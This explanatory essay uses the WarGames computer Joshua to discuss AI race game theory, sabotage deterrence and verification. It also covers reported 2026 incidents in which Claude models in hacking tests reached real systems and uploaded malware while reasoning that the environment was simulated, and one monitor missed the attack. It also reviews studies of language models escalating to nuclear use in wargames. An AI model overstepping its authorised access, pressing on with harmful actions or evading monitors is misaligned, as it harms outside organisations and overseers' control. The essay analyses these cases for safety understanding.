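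*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models the race mathematically. A catastrophe would harm the winner and the loser alike, so the harm appears in both payoffs and cancels out when a state compares deploying first with waiting. For example, suppose that a rival is already racing and that the total risk of catastrophe is 15% whether or not a second state joins. If C is the harm a catastrophe would do to that state, its expected payoff is 0.425 − 0.15C if it joins and −0.15C if it stays out. Joining is better however large C is, so the prospect of a worse catastrophe doesn't deter the state from racing.

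The cancellation depends on the second racer adding no risk. In the original example, the second racer adds nearly 13 percentage points of risk, which is why C matters there. The real figure could be higher if a second racer makes both sides hurry. Tan models a race already under way. He notes that RAND researchers modelled the choice before a race begins and found that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from losing control exceeds the first mover's advantage. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that agreement is easier to reach early.

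The winner's advantage might not be total. Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, asks what a country with a lead of a year or two would do next, since the lead achieves little if its rivals then catch up. To make the lead permanent, the country would have to stop rivals that have nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy and Lalwani argued in their 80,000 Hours interview that fear of nuclear reprisal would still limit what an AI leader could impose on a nuclear-armed rival, unless AI undermined deterrence. If they are right, losing the race would be less disastrous and a pause would have smaller downsides.

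Tan proposes changing the payoffs by making developers liable for the harm their systems cause, or by requiring the winner to share the prize, which would weaken the motive to be first. Both measures look easier to impose on companies than on governments. No court could collect damages after an extinction, as Tan concedes, so liability would have to deter developers beforehand.

### Sabotage and verification

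Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states should deter each other from racing to build superintelligence by threatening sabotage. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that sees a rival making a bid for AI dominance disables the project, by cyberattack if possible and by bombing data centres if necessary. If every state expects this, none gains by making a bid, so even states that do not trust each other can enforce joint restraint.

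In the worked example, sabotage deters a racer only if it leaves the racer worse off than a joint pause would. When C is 1, a lone racer can expect 0.70, compared with 0.50 from a joint pause. If sabotage brought the racer back to 0.50, the racer would lose nothing by trying. If sabotage left the racer at 0.30, racing would be better than a joint pause only while the chance of sabotage was below one half.

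In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the proposal "highly not crazy" if its assumptions hold. Those assumptions are demanding. A nuclear attack is unmistakable and the victim can retaliate afterwards, but sabotage has to happen before the rival succeeds, and nobody knows which training run will produce superintelligence. A state that acts too early has attacked an ordinary commercial project, and one that waits too long may be unable to act. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds that the three authors do not explain precisely how superintelligence would upset the balance of power, which their plan is meant to prevent. Katzke and Futerman fear that the attacks the plan relies on for stability could start a war.

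Katzke and Futerman prefer an agreement with inspections. They argue that a superintelligence project would be hard to hide, since it needs vast amounts of energy, long supply chains and many researchers, and that inspectors could distinguish it from civilian AI. The second claim is weaker because companies now train their most capable models as commercial products, and inspectors would have to decide when one of these had become a superintelligence project.

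The payoffs determine how good the inspections have to be. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a state should pause if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will pause too. In the worked example with C at 2.5, it needs to be 63% confident. Tan thinks verification could slow the early stages of a race but would become unstable near the end, when one side could abandon the agreement and finish first. Sharing the prize would reduce the temptation to do so.

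### Has anyone stopped?

No government has abstained from the race, alone or jointly. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (June 2026), the historian Niall Ferguson saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China. The following month, the research group AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

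The two governments have since begun to talk. In September they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and to a channel for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans must stay in the loop on major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). These steps could build the confidence that a trust dilemma requires, but they do not limit what either country builds.

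OpenAI has come closest to abstaining from the race. In July 2026, its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company paused some of its training for two weeks in August. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) stayed on hold after that, while smaller runs continued. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI said it wanted more evidence that its models were behaving as intended before going ahead.

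OpenAI's August pause was unilateral and temporary. The company was dealing with failures in its own systems and had not renounced superintelligence. It also had a private interest in caution, because another break-in could have driven away customers and damaged its expected public share offering. That fits Tan's argument that a developer responds more to harm it would bear itself than to a catastrophe everyone would share. OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, did not follow. It said in August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

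## The film's computer as a picture of AI that does not grasp the stakes

Joshua comes close to starting a war because of three faults. It has a fixed objective, a goal it pursues without checking whether doing so still serves the people who set it. It does not distinguish in practice between a simulated war and a real one. People have also given it control of the missiles. Writers who cite Joshua as a warning about AI tend to focus on one of these faults, and the remedy they favour depends on which one they choose.

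### The objective and the delegation

In *The ‘WarGames’ problem* (2026), an essay republished by Mapping Ignorance from The Conversation, the law professor Deven Desai uses the term "WarGames problem" for the behaviour of any AI that pursues a fixed objective, and blames the objective for that behaviour. AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had broken into other organisations' computers that year, and Desai objects to headlines that called the agents "rogue". Desai argues that if developers don't specify what software may do, they should not be surprised when it tries everything that might achieve its goal.

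Desai cites a standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which uses a chess machine to illustrate the problem. If the machine could reason and act beyond the board, and its only objective were to win, it might blackmail its opponent, bribe spectators to make noise while the opponent is thinking, or seize extra computing power, all without malfunctioning. Ordinary chess programs never do this because they can only move pieces. Joshua could do much more, and it searched for launch codes when it needed them to win.

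Crick blames the people who installed the machine. On this reading, Joshua is not malicious and works exactly as its designers intended, but it cannot adequately distinguish exploring a decision from having the authority to make it. The harder question is therefore what people should never have delegated. Crick borrows the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf's point that a system can do everything its designers wanted and still be hazardous.

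Desai proposes stating the limits, while Crick would withhold the authority. Limits are hard to state because someone has to think of them in advance, and few people would think to forbid a chess machine from bribing spectators. Withholding authority protects people even if nobody thought the objective through, as long as the machine cannot obtain the authority by itself.

### Real systems treated as a simulation

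Something similar to Joshua's failure to tell a game from reality happened in 2026, during tests of Anthropic's Claude models. To measure how well a model can hack, testers give it a fictional scenario and ask it to break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of information. In July, after reviewing 141,006 such runs, Anthropic reported three incidents in which a model had reached the internet and broken into a real organisation's systems. It later found a fourth, and searched about 481 million records without finding any others as serious. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

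Anthropic at first treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly written in their reasoning that the internet was simulated. In September, after a longer investigation, it revised that explanation and admitted that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now identified two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and recklessness, in which it keeps trying to finish the task even when that could do harm.

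In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not, and several times wrote that its next step would work either way. Anthropic's researchers then edited the evidence the model could see and restarted it from points in the middle of the incident. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

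Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because it shared a name with the fictional target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly decided it was a complete replica. It stopped its attack when it realised the mistake, but carried on in most of the researchers' re-runs.

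Mythos 5 resembles Joshua most closely. Evidence that a situation is real does little to restrain a system that would follow the same plan either way. Opus 4.7's behaviour gives Desai's remedy some support, since none of the instructions specified which systems were off limits and the model responded to hints about permission. Anthropic also found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they had done, which fits Desai's objection to the word "rogue". This is Anthropic's assessment of its own models, but it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models.

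The comparison with Joshua is unfair to the models in one respect, because unlike Joshua's, their instructions contained a falsehood. Newer models do somewhat better. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were willing to take a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. They did so only after writing that their environment was simulated, which this time was true. Safely testing how a model treats real systems requires a simulation, so a model that recognises the test may behave differently elsewhere.

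### Why Joshua stops

When Joshua stops at the end of the film after finding no winner, it may have learned only that the game is futile, the lesson Falken had tried to teach it. That would be enough to explain why it stops, even though the scene looks like a moment of moral understanding.

To separate the two explanations, suppose the programmers change one rule, so that a side wins if it has any survivors and the other side has none. The bombs do the same damage as before, but some of the wars that Joshua simulates might now end with a winner. Joshua, which has just found the launch codes, would then have a reason to start one of those wars. If changing the rule changes what Joshua does, then it did not stop because of the number of deaths.

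Joshua's original rule seems to take deaths into account only when they prevent a victory. The screen presumably shows "WINNER: NONE" because neither country survives. By that rule, a war that killed half of humanity and left one government standing would count as a win.

A machine that valued only winning would have no reason to stop even under the original rule. If a win is worth 1 and every other result is worth 0, then a hopeless war and holding fire are both worth 0. Joshua would prefer holding fire only if it counted a mutual loss as worse than not playing or disliked pointless games. A dislike of pointless games would be a weak safeguard, because a war with even a 1% chance of victory is not quite pointless. By contrast, a machine that subtracted 1 for every million deaths would value a war that killed 100 million people at about −100, and redefining victory would barely change that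 figure.

Real software has stopped playing a game without understanding anything. In 2013 the programmer Tom Murphy wrote a program that learned to play old Nintendo games. It analyzed a recording of a person playing to find values in the console's memory that tended to go up, such as the score. Then it tried many sequences of button presses and kept those that raised the values. It played Tetris terribly, piling up pieces without completing a single line, because placing each piece earned a few points. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it pressed pause and never resumed. Murphy quoted Joshua's line in describing the result.

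The program did not understand what losing meant, and it could resume play as easily as it had paused. In another game, Bubble Bobble, it paused when all the continuations it had tried looked bad. It kept searching for about a thousand game frames until it found a good continuation by chance, then unpaused and killed three monsters.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Joshua knew nuclear war only as a game. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, learn from vast amounts of human writing and can describe what a nuclear weapon would do to a city, so they might be expected to show more restraint. But Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, argues that people approach a wargame as a test of survival, while a language model optimizes its output for whatever goals the game sets.

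In the best-known experiment, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games, lasting 329 turns in all (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). Each turn, both sides announced an intention and privately chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement.

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of all nuclear-level actions, a category that includes threats, and after only 18% of those that reached actual use. (*Shall we play a game?*, a blog post about the study by Payne (2026), gives the 25% figure for actual use, which does not match the paper.) No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving ground, from a symbolic concession to surrender.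 The mildest action any model took was returning to its pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times.

All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because a rule that simulated accidents made its chosen action more extreme.

Every one of these games produced a winner, so they did not pose Joshua's problem. The rules allowed for mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn, and no game ended that way. Otherwise the more aggressive side gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A state could therefore gain by attacking its rival's cities while the rival held back, much as in the thought experiment about the last survivor. The gravest threats also had their full effect on territory only after someone had used a nuclear weapon. The victory conditions did not count deaths. Some of the briefings also encouraged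 aggression, and one told the players that success required "decisive nuclear action".

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every time it faced another model. When it played against itself, the game ran for the full 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. In games with a deadline, it used nuclear weapons every time and won 75% of them, though it still tried to confine its strikes to military targets. Payne suspects that OpenAI's safety training made the model reluctant to escalate, as Joshua never is, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance.

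Payne's results resemble earlier ones. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five language models through wargames. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all of them were prone to sudden escalation and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. But Payne's 21 games are a small sample, and the three models he tested are no longer the newest. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) notes that rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, can change what a model decides.

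League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected the same result but did not get it at first. Their players led two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a border dispute. They set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu, much like in the open-ended wargames that Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Shall We Play a Game?*. In the first version, both countries staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, League and Dawson gave Red extra tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players began to use nuclear weapons.

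League and Dawson suggest that a game's objectives cause escalation, rather than a disposition in the model causing it. They were answering Panda and Reddie (2026), who argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that the cause is training text with a lot of coercion and deterrence theory and relatively little about de-escalation. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and admit they cannot tell which explanation is right. Still, the last change they made was to Red's objective, which is some evidence that a fixed objective matters as much for language models as it did for Joshua.

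The rules of a game also affect how often it ends in a nuclear victory. *Age of LLM* (2026) pitted models, including the newer GPT-5.5, against each other in a strategy game that a player could win with nuclear weapons or by conquest. Of 36 matches, 28 ended in a nuclear victory and one in peace. All 18 matches played under earlier rules, which made enemy bases harder to conquer, ended in a nuclear victory.

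Objectives and rules cannot fully explain the models' choices. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models each played a country called Alpha, whose rival, Beta, had no nuclear weapons. After nine scripted rounds of rising tension, each model chose Alpha's final move. A nuclear launch would destroy Beta and win the game without any possible retaliation, so a machine built only to win would launch every time. Yet *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* reports that some models recommended a strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese instead of English. Since only the language had changed, something the models learned in training must have affected their choice, as Panda and Reddie's explanation would predict.

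In the same experiment, several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine took part once the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. So some models, unlike Joshua, treat games differently from real decisions. But they rely on the prompt to tell them which is which, and in Anthropic's tests the prompt was wrong.

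### Keeping authority from the machine

EFF, a digital-rights group, thinks such fears mistake a human decision for a property of AI. In its view, stories such as *WarGames* and reports of models too ready to attack share the premise that people have let a computer launch weapons, or that a computer has convinced them an attack is imminent. People decide whether to let computers control weapons, and EFF's advice is that "We could just not" give them that control.

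None of the models in Payne's study controlled a weapon, and Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. These are fair objections to the more alarming readings of the study. Rautenbach, writing for the European Leadership Network, also expects that humans will mostly keep the final say on nuclear use, but warns that advice from AI could push them towards escalation.

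The film shows that danger as well. Keeping the missiles under human control would not have prevented the false alarm, which nearly led NORAD's generals to retaliate before Joshua had the launch codes. Something similar happened when Anthropic tested its monitoring software on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. One monitor missed the attack because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated, although other monitors caught the attack.

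EFF's advice also assumes that a machine has only the powers people choose to give it. But Anthropic's models entered the systems of organisations that had not given them access. And although the Air Force put Joshua in charge of the missiles, nobody gave it the launch codes.
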